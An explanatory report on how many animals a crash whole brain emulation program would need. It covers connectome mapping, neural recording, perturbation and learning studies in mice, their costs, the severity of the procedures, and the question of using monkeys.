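# Animal experiments in a crash program for whole brain emulation

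## What a crash brain emulation program is and why it would need animals

A whole brain emulation would be a computer model that behaves like a particular brain because it reproduces that brain's internal workings at some chosen level of detail. Nobody has yet built a convincing one, even for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. A crash program would be a centrally funded attempt to emulate a human brain quickly by running many lines of work at once rather than one after another. No such program exists. People who discuss one usually imagine it taking place during an AI pause, an enforced halt to the development of more capable frontier AI systems, when emulation could catch up.

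Researchers could not do most of the necessary experiments on people, so they would use animals, starting with flies and fish, then mice, and perhaps monkeys. Anyone planning such a program would have to say how many animals of each species it needs, how much the experiments would harm them, and which country would allow it.

### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a technical survey of the field, defines a simulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any internal process. An emulation has to produce those outputs through the same internal chain of causes as the original. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary, which may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But the diary holds too little information to determine the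 brain of the person who wrote it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

The distinction goes back to a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Zanichelli and colleagues add a minimum standard, "minimal brain emulation", which a model must meet to count as an emulation. Their scales cover, among other things, how accurate the wiring is, how many cell types the model includes and whether its connections can change. To call an emulation "whole", they require it to include at least 90% of the brain's neurons. A model can meet the minimum standard and still be a poor copy, so researchers assess its quality separately by comparing its predictions with the living original. Max Schons, who led the project, gives a shorter list in *Building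 Brains on a Computer* (2026): a wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, an accurate account of neural activity, and changes in the wiring caused by activity. No existing model of any species has all of these.

Some projects with similar-sounding names need no animals. Stanford University is starting a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. It will collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes the methods, which are non-invasive. People lie in a strong MRI scanner and, in separate sessions, wear sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields. The resulting model may predict human brain activity well, but it will not contain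 the wiring of anybody's neurons, so in the terms above it is a simulation. An ethics committee could reasonably ask why an emulation program cannot use Stanford's methods, and the program would need a good answer.

### Why some people want it quickly

The main argument for emulation comes from AI safety. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the record of a two-day meeting of thirty researchers in Oxfordshire, describes emulation as a possible route to software intelligence that shares human values because it derives directly from human brains. If the usual way of building advanced AI is dangerous, it might help to have such minds first. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue with David Dalrymple, Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart, adds the more practical hope of copying AI safety researchers and running the copies faster than people can think.

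An obvious problem with a crash program is that emulation may arrive too late. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, puts human emulation decades away unless human-level AI arrives first and helps. On that view, emulation could matter only if a global moratorium held AI back. Otherwise cheaper and more capable AI systems would already exist, while a single human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips, costing $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The memo gives about a 1% chance that emulations turn out to be useful in principle and that the world also agrees on a moratorium. That figure is the product of one person's guesses, and a reader may well put it higher, but the claim that emulation depends on a pause is harder to dispute.

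Other critics think the work would do harm because partial results, such as an accurate model of how neurons learn, could help AI developers long before anyone had a whole emulation. Foresight Institute notes that earlier discussions of this worry reached no consensus. The 2026 memo estimates that a $100 million investment would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. A pause in AI development would weaken the objection while it lasted, but developers could still use the published findings once it ended. The reason to hurry is that a pause might collapse. If governments could be relied on to hold AI back for fifty years, emulation could proceed at the ordinary pace of neuroscience, with ordinary numbers of animals.

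### Which work needs an animal, and in what state

The technical work divides into recording brain activity, mapping brain structure and modeling.

Recording neural activity requires a living animal. Researchers either insert electrodes, which record the electrical signals of hundreds to thousands of cells, or engineer neurons to carry a protein that glows when the cell is active and watch them through a microscope. The optical method can now record about a million neurons in a mouse, around 1% of its brain, though too slowly to detect every signal. Both methods usually require surgery. Recordings alone are often not enough, because many different models can fit the same data. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore also call for perturbation, which means switching chosen neurons on or off, for instance with light, to see what they cause. A program would need living animals again at the end to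 test whether the finished model predicts activity that its builders held back from it.

Mapping produces a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses between them, and it requires a dead animal. Technicians fix the brain chemically, remove it, cut it into sections often just tens of nanometers thick, and image the sections under an electron microscope. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve the synapses. Software then traces the neurons through the images, and people correct its errors in a step called proofreading. Tissue starts to break down soon after death, so laboratories commonly pump the fixative through the blood vessels of a deeply anesthetized animal. Once fixed, the brain keeps, so imaging can take years and doesn't involve live animals.

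Modeling needs no animals, only a great deal of data from the other two. Schons argues that the central difficulty of emulation is acquiring the measurements that set each neuron's parameters, more than storing or computing them.

The most valuable data come from aligned datasets, which are made by recording an animal's neural activity and then mapping the same animal's brain. A group from Harvard, Janelia and Google Research spent five years on one for the larval zebrafish. Schons reports that after hundreds of trial-and-error attempts, they recorded 70,000 neurons in a single fish during behavioral tasks, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019. The final dataset contains only one fish, but the earlier attempts presumably used many more.

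No known method can record every neuron in a living mammal's brain, and none is likely to soon. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning from worms, flies and fish how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behavior, then applying those rules to maps of larger brains, with sparser recordings as a check. How many living mice and monkeys a program needs depends heavily on whether this works. If structure predicts function well, most of the mammals could be killed for mapping without ever carrying an implant. Otherwise, the program would again need long recordings in living animals. Schons finds the approach promising but still speculative.

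### Why human data are not enough

Human brains are available after death, and researchers map pieces of them. The largest piece mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimeter of cortex. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, proofreaders had fully corrected 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Better software will raise that number, but it cannot supply the activity that a dead brain no longer has.

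Researchers record from single neurons in living people only in patients in clinical settings, and only in very small volumes of the brain. Scanners cover the whole brain but cannot resolve single neurons. A 2024 model from Fudan University in China shows the limits of using scans alone. It simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of real speed, but its builders had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. Schons puts the resolution of that scan at a million times coarser than the width of a cell. The model is an impressive feat of computing, but as a copy of that author's brain it is mostly guesswork.

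Animals would also reduce the risk of losing a person to a failed attempt. Mapping destroys the brain, so a team that discovered afterwards that it had missed an important molecule, or that the gel had distorted one region, could not map that brain again. The 2026 memo concludes that a team would almost certainly want to complete at least one whole mouse first, and plausibly many, and that a cautious team might add monkeys. At the Foresight workshop, Robert McIntyre of Nectome thought uploading a human might be possible within five years, but he still wanted experiments on simpler brains first. Even in the memo's scenario with superintelligent AI, testing on mice takes two to four months, because chemistry and tissue limit the speed of the work.

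Human brain organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from human cells, could replace animals in some of this testing. Dalrymple proposes recording an organoid while it is alive, slicing and scanning it, and checking whether a model built from the scan reproduces the recorded activity. That would be a good test of stains, microscopes and software, and sparing animals is worthwhile. But testing whether a copy preserves memory and behavior requires a subject that has both, which an organoid does not. As the dialogue points out, researchers could check whether an uploaded worm still remembers where it learned to forage, but they could check nothing comparable in an organoid.

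### Cost, dates and the price of speed

Schons gives the most usable estimates, all of which depend on succeeding with a small brain first. A well-validated emulation of a fruit fly or larval zebrafish might take three to eight years and cost about $100 million. A first convincing mouse emulation might then arrive in the 2030s and cost about $1 billion, and a first human emulation might arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions. Schons calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the mouse could take ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more. Taken at face value, these estimates put the first human emulation between the late 2040s and the late 2090s, at a cost of up to several hundred billion dollars.

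Other forecasts are similar or far more optimistic. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) also estimates a few decades. The startup Eon Systems plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. But Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls its virtual fly "very much a work-in-progress", which is a reason not to plan around the mouse date.

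Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because their builders will pool data from many individuals to get enough coverage. The safety argument requires a copy of a particular person whose judgment people already trust. The dates above for human emulation do not include that further step.

Money could shorten the schedule, up to a point. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, and a field of that size cannot hire, train and build laboratories quickly. A crash program can save time by starting on mice before the fish results are in, and on monkeys before the mouse results are in. It can also try several recording and mapping methods at once, knowing that most will fail.

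Each of these choices uses animals. If a staining recipe misses a receptor that turns out to matter, a laboratory working step by step finds out after its first few mice and changes the recipe. Eight sites that start together on the same recipe use eight times as many mice before they find out. Central control could reduce this loss by making sites share tissue and report failures immediately, but only if this is planned from the start. A crash program would also need many animals at once. Breeders can produce more mice within months, but monkeys take years to raise, so a sudden large order for monkeys competes for animals that already exist.

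The technical literature offers little help here. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave out ethical and social questions, and Schons also sets aside the ethics of emulation. Schons's essay outlines a "Brain Fab", a facility with separate cores for imaging, neural dynamics, computing and animal housing, but does not specify how many animals it would hold.

### The three Rs and the severity classes

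Regulators apply the three Rs to this work. The British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch set these out in 1959 as duties to replace animals where another method will do, to use no more animals than the question requires (reduction), and to refine procedures so that the animals suffer less. These duties can conflict. Recording from one monkey for years instead of from several for months uses fewer animals but increases the burden on that monkey.

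Severity classes grade the harm to each animal. Under Directive 2010/63/EU, the European Union's law on animals used for scientific purposes, a procedure is "non-recovery" if it takes place entirely under general anesthesia and the animal never wakes. Other procedures are mild, moderate or severe, depending on how intense and prolonged the suffering is. The Directive lists opening the skull, under anesthesia and with pain relief, as an example of a moderate procedure. Anesthetizing a mouse once so that its brain can be fixed and mapped would normally count as non-recovery. Giving a mouse an implant to collect an aligned dataset would usually count as at least moderate, and weeks of recording with the mouse's head held still could make the procedure severe.

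## Choosing the mouse studies

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons in a little under half a cubic centimeter. No single experiment can capture its wiring, its activity and how it learns, so a program would have to run several kinds of study. These differ greatly in what the mouse goes through.

Mapping would probably come first, because imaging a brain takes years and the mice can be killed while under anesthesia. Recording from living mice would start at the same time. Perturbation is most useful once researchers have a model whose predictions they can test. Studies of learning would come last because they depend on all the others. A crash program would overlap these stages.

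| Study | Preparation | While the mouse is awake |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | None, or a virus injection if the neurons need barcodes | Nothing further |
| Recording with electrodes | Metal bar cemented to the skull, small holes drilled in it | Head held still; restricted water if there is a task |
| Recording with a microscope | Genetic modification or a virus, head bar, glass window in the skull | Head held still; restricted water if there is a task |
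| Perturbation | The same, plus a gene for a light-sensitive protein and sometimes an optical fiber | Light pulses during recording or behavior |
| Learning | As for recording | Daily sessions for weeks, often on restricted water |

All of these studies normally end with perfusion, the pumping of fixative through the blood vessels of the anesthetized mouse.

### Mapping with electron microscopes

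After perfusion, technicians remove the brain and stain the part they want with heavy metals so that cell membranes show up under an electron beam. They then harden it in resin for cutting and imaging. Software has to line up the images before it can trace the neurons and mark the synapses.

The best-documented example in a mouse is MICrONS, a consortium that mapped about one cubic millimeter of visual cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how a machine cut the block into 27,972 sections, each about 40 nanometers thick, over 12 days. People watched it in shifts around the clock, ready to stop it at once, because losing several sections in a row would break the path of every neuron that crossed the gap. Five automated microscopes then ran for about six months and produced two petabytes of images, in which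 software found more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Problems during cutting and imaging still left the finished volume in two parts.

Proofreading takes much longer than imaging. The software makes "split" errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and "merge" errors, which join two neurons into one. According to Schons, a person needs 20 to 30 minutes to correct a fruit fly neuron but can need 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has far more branches. By January 2025, proofreaders had corrected just over 1,700 axons (the long output fibers of neurons) in the MICrONS volume. Ngai explains in *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is still paying for more proofreading. Even a partly corrected map is useful. Bae and colleagues could follow 94 corrected axons to nearly 70,000 synapses on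 about 20,000 other neurons.

The next projects are about ten times larger. In 2023 the NIH began BRAIN CONNECTS, a program of 11 projects with $150 million over five years. A $33 million project led by Harvard set out to map ten cubic millimeters of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory. Another, led by the Allen Institute, will image up to ten cubic millimeters of a loop through the cortex, the basal ganglia and the thalamus. Zanichelli and colleagues report that changes in NIH priorities in early 2025 seem to have affected the Harvard project, although its technical work appears to be continuing without NIH money.

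Ten cubic millimeters is only 2% to 3% of a mouse brain. The Allen Institute's project will use two microscopes that scan with 91 electron beams each. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging a whole brain in five years would take 40 to 50 such microscopes.

### Expansion microscopy and protein barcodes

Ordinary light microscopes are cheaper and can show molecules in color, but they cannot resolve anything much smaller than 200 nanometers, and many of the structures that matter are 10 or 20 times smaller. Expansion microscopy gets around this limit by enlarging the tissue. Technicians soak the fixed brain in chemicals that fill it with a gel similar to the absorbent material in diapers, and attach the tissue's proteins to the gel. They then soften the tissue and add water, which makes the gel swell and pulls the proteins apart while keeping their relative positions.

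The LICONN method expands mouse cortex about 16 times in each direction. Its developers imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimeter in six and a half hours, in enough detail to trace every neuron. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* converts this to about 1.3 cubic millimeters per microscope per year. Imaging a whole mouse brain would therefore take 70 such microscopes five years. A faster design, ExA-SPIM, gathers data 56 times as quickly and costs $175,000 to $250,000 per microscope, but its images are still too coarse for tracing every neuron. Its developers are working on a sharper lens, which a crash program should probably fund early, since better optics would save years of imaging without using more mice.

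Expansion also makes it possible to give neurons protein barcodes. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes PRISM, the method that the nonprofit research organization E11 Bio uses to do this. Researchers use viruses to deliver genes for 18 harmless marker proteins, and each neuron makes a random combination of them. After the mouse has died and its brain has been expanded in the gel, technicians stain for a few of the proteins, take pictures, wash the stain out and repeat with the next few. Each neuron's code records whether each of the 18 proteins is present, which allows 262,144 combinations.

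That is far fewer than the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain, so hundreds of neurons would share each code. Software can tolerate this if neurons with the same code rarely pass near each other. E11 Bio hopes to reach millions of combinations or more. In a pilot on about a hundredth of a cubic millimeter of mouse hippocampus, barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as a single color did. The software could also reconnect pieces of a neuron across gaps of hundreds of micrometers, which would make some samples with missing tissue usable.

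Barcoding is harder on the mouse, because its neurons have to make the proteins while they are alive. Researchers inject the virus, let the mouse wake up, and keep it alive, usually for weeks, before killing it. Barcoding would therefore move every mapped mouse out of the non-recovery class.

Better software might make barcodes unnecessary. PATHFINDER, a tool from Google Research, was trained on thousands of neurons that people had already corrected. It scores whether joining two fragments would produce something that looks like a real neuron, and rejects the joins that would not. Schons reports that it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. A program could test both approaches on existing tissue before deciding whether to inject thousands of mice.

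### What a whole mouse connectome would cost

In 2023 Wellcome, the British research charity, published *Scaling up connectomics*, a plan for mapping a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. Its proposed goal was to finish in 10 to 15 years. Schons summarizes its estimates as $200 million to $300 million for imaging, using 20 microscopes for about five years, and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. The whole job might take up to 17 years. Payne's breakdown of the same estimates adds about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons. Proofreading would account for roughly 86% to 95% of the total cost.

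Wellcome estimated that the proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years. That is around three hours per neuron, far less than the 40 hours in Schons's example. The figure is probably lower because three-quarters of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most are tiny and simple.

Schons now thinks a whole mouse connectome could be completed in about five years for $100 million. Expansion microscopy makes imaging cheaper, and PATHFINDER and barcodes together would remove most of the proofreading. Nearly all of the difference between the two estimates is due to how much human proofreading remains.

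The $100 million figure looks too low for a first brain. If PATHFINDER's 80-fold saving held across the entire brain, Wellcome's proofreading bill would still be about $90 million to $260 million, with microscopes still to pay for. To reach $100 million, barcodes would have to remove most of the remaining proofreading cost. Schons's essay later gives a higher estimate of low hundreds of millions of dollars for the first mouse connectome and tens of millions for each one after that. Even that estimate depends on proofreading becoming almost automatic. A planner would do better to budget with the higher estimate and treat $100 million as a target.

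The five-year schedule is similarly ambitious. Payne's December 2024 plan is to increase the imaged volume about tenfold every year, starting from the pilot. It would reach roughly one cubic millimeter by the end of 2026, a hundred by the end of 2028 and a whole brain in 2029. E11 Bio is developing the barcodes, so the plan is a statement of its goals as well as a forecast. In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025) say only that mouse connectomes could soon come within reach.

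Payne estimates that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, and therefore wants to process and compress the images as they arrive. But if a team throws away the originals and later discovers a mistake in the processing, it would need to image another mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a compression method that shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold without harming the tracing. A program should check that something similar works for expanded, multicolored tissue before it images a whole brain.

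### Why one connectome is not enough

A complete map of one mouse would describe an animal of one sex at one age. The brain is still changing in young adults. One study that Zanichelli and colleagues cite counted about 57 million neurons at four weeks and 69 million at fifteen weeks. Even genetically identical mice living in standard laboratory conditions show stable differences in how anxious, exploratory and sociable they are. With a single map, nobody could tell which features of the animal's wiring are typical of mice.

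The first complete map of an adult fruit fly brain came from a female. A separate team has since mapped the brain and nerve cord of a male, as described in Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome*. The male map contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A mouse brain has about 400 times as many, so repeating the work for the other sex would be much more expensive.

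Neurons are also harder to match between individual mammals than between individual flies. Bae and colleagues point out that a fly cell type often consists of a few neurons with similar functions in every fly, so a map of one fly helps in studying another. A mouse cell type contains a huge number of neurons that respond to different things, so knowing a neuron's type in one mouse is little help in predicting what the corresponding neuron does in another, if one exists.

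Two male and two female mice of the same age would be a sensible minimum. Four brains are too few for reliable statistics, but they would give a rough idea of how much wiring differs within each sex and between the sexes. The program would also need spares, since a brain can be lost to poor fixation, uneven staining, a torn gel or a failed cutting run.

Wellcome recommends also mapping many smaller pieces of mouse brain, from animals whose neural activity or molecules researchers have measured. A small piece is far cheaper to image than a whole brain, but measuring activity is worse for the mice because they undergo surgery and recording before their brains are mapped. Ten whole-brain maps without recordings might cause less suffering than ten small maps with them.

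### Recording from living mice

Physical limits prevent any method from recording all of a mouse's neurons. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimeters. Electrodes can go deeper, but they damage the tissue they pass through, and enough of them to reach every neuron would destroy the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no way around these limits except, speculatively, "neural dust", tiny sensors scattered through the tissue.

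Researchers have recorded a million neurons at once with light beads microscopy, which splits each laser pulse into a series of spots at different depths, so that one sweep of the laser covers a volume instead of a flat plane. The recordings cover more than a tenth of the neocortex but none of the deep regions. The microscope reads each neuron only twice a second, although some neurons fire 50 times a second or more. The mouse needs a large window in its skull and has to keep its head still. To make one such window, surgeons replaced the top of the skull with curved glass, which stayed clear enough for imaging for at least 11 weeks.

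Electrodes record individual signals and reach deep brain regions, but they capture few neurons per mouse. The standard tool is the Neuropixels probe, a thin silicon needle with hundreds of recording sites along it. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience laboratories, ran the largest standardized survey using this probe. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* reports the survey's final data from 139 mice (94 male and 45 female), covering 699 probe insertions and 279 brain areas.

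Each of those mice had at least two operations. In the first, researchers anesthetized the mouse, removed its scalp and cemented a metal bar to its skull. The mouse then learned to turn a small wheel with its front paws to move a striped patch from the side of a screen to the center. A correct turn earned three microliters of liquid, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a delay. The mice could drink freely except on training days, when thirst motivated them to work for the reward. Once a mouse had mastered the task, researchers anesthetized it again and drilled one or two holes about a millimeter across. It had at least two hours to recover before they clamped its head and lowered up to two probes into its brain. They could record up to four times through each hole, and could drill more holes in some mice later. At the end, the researchers killed and perfused the mice to find the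 probes' tracks.

The 139 mice are only those whose data passed every check. A session counted only if the mouse completed at least 250 trials and got at least 90% of the easiest ones right. Researchers also excluded recordings with serious electrical interference and those where they could not find the probe's track afterwards. The total leaves out mice that never learned the task or whose only recordings failed, so 139 is a minimum for the number of animals used.

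The probes picked up 621,733 separate signals, but only 75,708 clearly came from single neurons, or about 545 per mouse. At the same rate, recording each of a mouse brain's neurons once would take nearly 130,000 mice, with only a fragment of each brain recorded. The survey also found that the task explained only a small part of the neurons' activity. To cover more of the brain's normal activity, a program would have to record mice sleeping, exploring, feeding and meeting other mice, as well as performing tasks.

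The Allen Institute has built similar collections. Its largest Neuropixels set contains over 200,000 signals from 81 mice that had learned to detect changes in pictures, often recorded with six probes in each mouse. An earlier set has more than 40,000 signals from mice that only watched a screen. Passive viewing is easier on the mice because they don't have to be kept thirsty and need little training, but it reveals less about decisions.

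Better probes should reduce the number of mice needed. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* (Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that records from four times as many sites at once as the previous model. The team used two of these probes to record from more than 20 brain regions in trained mice. A program starting now should standardize on probes like these before any large survey, because switching partway through would make data from the early mice harder to compare with data from the later ones.

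### Pooling data from different mice

Because researchers can learn so little from each mouse, a mouse emulation will have to combine data from many. This works only if what they learn about one brain carries over to others. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* provides some evidence that it does. The researchers trained one network on activity from the visual cortex of eight mice, then kept the shared core and retrained only the parts specific to each new mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that this method predicted activity better than training a separate network on each mouse.

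The evidence from fish is less encouraging. Another group found that first training a model on two larval zebrafish did not improve its predictions for a third. This is a single result on a new test, and more fish or a better method might change it.

*Inpainting the Neural Picture* tries a more direct approach, using recordings from 20 of the International Brain Laboratory's mice. Each session covered between three and seven of the eight brain areas studied. The researchers hid one recorded area per session, had a model predict its activity from the other recorded areas, and compared the prediction with the real data. A crash program should run this test after each batch of mice. If adding another 20 mice no longer improves the predictions for hidden areas, the program can stop recording and spend its money elsewhere.

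### Recording and mapping the same mouse

Researchers cannot learn from pooled data how a particular neuron's wiring produces its activity. For that, they need an aligned dataset, which measures wiring and activity in the same cells. MICrONS is the largest aligned dataset for a mammal, and Bae and colleagues describe in detail what happened to the mouse.

The mouse was a male, bred to carry a gene that made its excitatory neurons glow when active. Researchers operated on it when it was 64 days old. They gave it anesthesia and painkillers, removed about a square centimeter of skin, cemented a steel washer to the skull and drilled a hole four millimeters across. Then they cut away the membrane covering the brain and sealed the hole with glass. Imaging began 11 days later and lasted six days, with 19 completed scans of about 84 minutes each. The mouse therefore spent over four hours a day with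 its head clamped above a treadmill, watching film clips that included scenes from *The Matrix*. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that mice quickly got used to the restraint and could walk, groom and shift their posture. Between sessions the mouse lived alone in its cage. Its body went into the mapping pipeline 23 days after the operation.

The recordings, which covered about 76,000 neurons, have already shown that neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect with each other, both within and between visual areas. This supports the hope that a program could predict some of a neuron's activity from its wiring alone, but an emulation needs far more detail.

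The researchers operated on 31 mice to get this one. They shortlisted eight based on how well the surgery and recovery had gone, whether blood vessels blocked the view, and whether the brain tissue had come out and stained properly, then picked the best. The success rate was therefore between one in four and one in 31, depending on how strict a program is. Some of the rejected mice had presumably been through the whole experiment, since nobody can judge how well a brain has stained until the animal is dead.

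The aligned zebrafish dataset took hundreds of attempts, and it also needed a series of steps to succeed in the same fish. Researchers held the fish's head still in a gel and recorded its brain for about two hours while it responded to nine kinds of visual scene. Electrodes on its motor nerves detected when it was trying to swim, and the scene moved accordingly. Its brain then had to stay intact through fixation, cutting and imaging. Its connectome was due in 2026. There may have been fewer fish than attempts, because some of the failed attempts may have reused a fish, but any attempt that fails during cutting uses one up.

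If an aligned dataset depends on five steps and each works half the time, only one animal in 32 will get through all five. If the program can raise each step to 80%, about one in three will. Much of that improvement comes from practicing each step separately, on tissue from mice that died for other reasons, before combining the steps in an animal that has gone through weeks of recording. The people running a crash program would be tempted to skip this practice, because it takes months and produces no data.

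### Perturbation

A model of mouse visual cortex from the Allen Institute shows why recordings alone are not enough. It contained about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones, and matched real mice on average firing rates and on how neurons responded to moving stripes. But when researchers later compared it with a different electrical signal from the same kind of probe, it did not fit, and they had to change its connections. Switching neurons on and off in a living mouse is a much tougher test, because the model has to predict what happens next.

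Researchers usually do this with optogenetics. They give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, either by breeding or by injecting a virus, and then turn the neurons on or off with light. Ordinary light affects every neuron in its path that carries the protein. More advanced lasers can target individual cells, but even the deepest-reaching ones work only to a depth of about 1 to 1.3 millimeters. To reach deeper, surgeons have to implant an optical fiber, and researchers can then no longer target individual cells.

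No mouse project has done this systematically enough to provide a reliable number of animals. The nearest comparison is in fruit flies, where one group silenced 23 types of visual neuron, one type at a time, and filmed 459 pairs of flies courting, or about 20 pairs per type. The group then trained a model on the results, switching off the unit that matched the cell type silenced in each fly. A mouse has far more cell types, so testing them all this way would take an enormous number of animals. A program should instead use its models to choose the experiments, because there is little reason to operate on a mouse when two good models predict the same response.

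Mice can now move freely during some of these experiments. EARA's *Device allows brain research in mice in their natural environments* reports that a team at Cornell University has built a small wireless implant that records neurons and stimulates them with light for three to nine hours at a time. Miniature microscopes are another option, though one that records about a thousand neurons weighs just under three grams, an eighth of a typical mouse's body weight. These devices collect much less data than a large microscope, but they spare the mouse hours of restraint and let researchers study behavior that an animal with its head clamped never shows, such as mating, fighting and hunting for food.

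### Molecular and cell-type atlases

A wiring diagram from an electron microscope shows where the synapses are but reveals little about which molecules they contain. Those molecules affect how strongly a synapse acts and how easily a neuron fires. Atlases of cell types supply part of this information by recording which genes each type of cell uses. Making them requires only dead tissue. The US BRAIN Initiative has already paid for several atlases of the mouse brain, so a crash program would have little reason to repeat the work.

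Connecting the atlases to a wiring diagram is harder. Bae and colleagues did it for one type of inhibitory neuron, the Martinotti cell, using Patch-seq, which records a cell's electrical behavior, gene activity and shape. Researchers can then look for the same shape in the connectome.

Expansion microscopy could avoid this matching by staining the proteins directly in the brain that the program is mapping. One team has imaged more than 20 proteins in the same piece of mouse brain. But each round of imaging shows only about four to six proteins, and Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds. At five per round, 200 proteins would take 40 rounds, each adding microscope time and another chance to damage the gel. The program will have to choose a shorter list, and if it leaves out a protein that matters, it will need new brains. It should settle the list by testing small pieces of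 brain from a few mice before imaging any whole brain.

Chemical signals that spread between neurons are a bigger gap, because researchers have to measure them in living mice. Researchers have glowing sensors for dopamine, serotonin and several others. Mass spectrometry has found 500 to 850 small proteins called peptides in the mouse brain. About half of them belong to known signaling families, and sensors exist for only a handful of the peptides.

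### Learning over days and weeks

A program would know least about which experiments to run when studying learning. The existing large datasets contain little about it. The International Brain Laboratory recorded from mice that had already finished training, so its map shows activity in trained brains. The MICrONS mouse watched films for six days and had no task to learn.

A proper study would follow the same neurons from before the first lesson until after the last. Researchers could put a window in a mouse's skull, let the animal recover, and then image the same area every day while it learned. The window can stay clear for long enough, but recognizing the same neuron each day is difficult because brain tissue shifts and deforms. Even over six days, the MICrONS researchers had to match about 115,000 glowing outlines to only 76,000 neurons. Matching over several weeks will be less certain.

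Mapping has a worse problem because it kills the mouse. Researchers cannot map the same brain before and after it learns something, so they would have to train a group of mice, kill some at each stage, and compare their wiring with that of untrained mice. If wiring already varies a lot between mice, that variation could easily hide the small changes that learning makes, and the groups would have to be large. Nobody can calculate how large until the first few mouse maps show how much ordinary wiring varies, so a program should not fix the size of its learning studies before then, even if its funders want a number.

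The choice of lesson also affects how much the mice suffer. A mouse can learn to fear a place in a single session, after a few electric shocks. Researchers also know roughly where to look for the memory. They have reproduced the activity patterns seen when a mouse recalls a fearful experience by stimulating hippocampal neurons that took part in it. Learning a task for a water reward is less frightening but can take weeks of thirst and restraint. A fear lesson might be the better test of whether a copied brain has kept a memory, but a program would need to justify the shocks. Letting mice learn where food is hidden would be gentler than either, but it would be useful only if the wireless devices can record enough neurons.

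### Mouse programs under way in 2026

A crash program could build on the projects active in 2026, but none of them would replace it. BRAIN CONNECTS aims to have scanned about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a whole one by 2033. E11 Bio's target date is earlier, but its method still has to scale up by several orders of magnitude. *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (The Transmitter, October 2026) reported on a project led by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the fruit fly connectome. Bock wants to make fast imaging available across biology, which could help a mouse program by spreading equipment and skills.

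Eon Systems talks more openly than any other company about emulating a mouse. It announced its virtual fly in March 2026, and *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation* (Nemitz, 2026) repeated its description of the fly as a real copy. Eon's Michael Andregg went further in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), claiming "91% behavior accuracy" for the fly. The same percentage appears in the 2024 study that supplied Eon's neuron model, where it refers to 164 predictions, mainly about feeding and grooming, and not to the share of a fly's behavior that the virtual fly reproduces. Andregg also acknowledges that the model cannot form long-term memories and that Eon had to guess how the fly's brain connects to its body, because nobody had scanned the body.

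In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) discusses the wave of virtual flies that followed the release of the male connectome. He writes that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that most of the demonstrations whose code was available do not run the full loop from sensation to movement. One virtual fly that appeared to play a video game had learned a single track and barely used its eyes.

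Eon plans to produce a mouse emulation by about March 2028, according to The Decoder. Eon's fly model relied on a connectome that others had spent years making, and no such map exists for the mouse brain. Even on E11 Bio's schedule, one would not be ready until late 2029. Eon could release some kind of virtual mouse by its target date, with wiring estimated from partial data. But a program that cut its own mapping or recording because it expected to use Eon's results would probably have to order the mice later anyway.

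## Deciding whether the program needs monkeys

Whether to use monkeys is the most important choice the program would make. Monkeys are expensive and slow to train, and using them would attract far more opposition than using mice. But without them, the first primate brain the program tried to emulate would be a human one.

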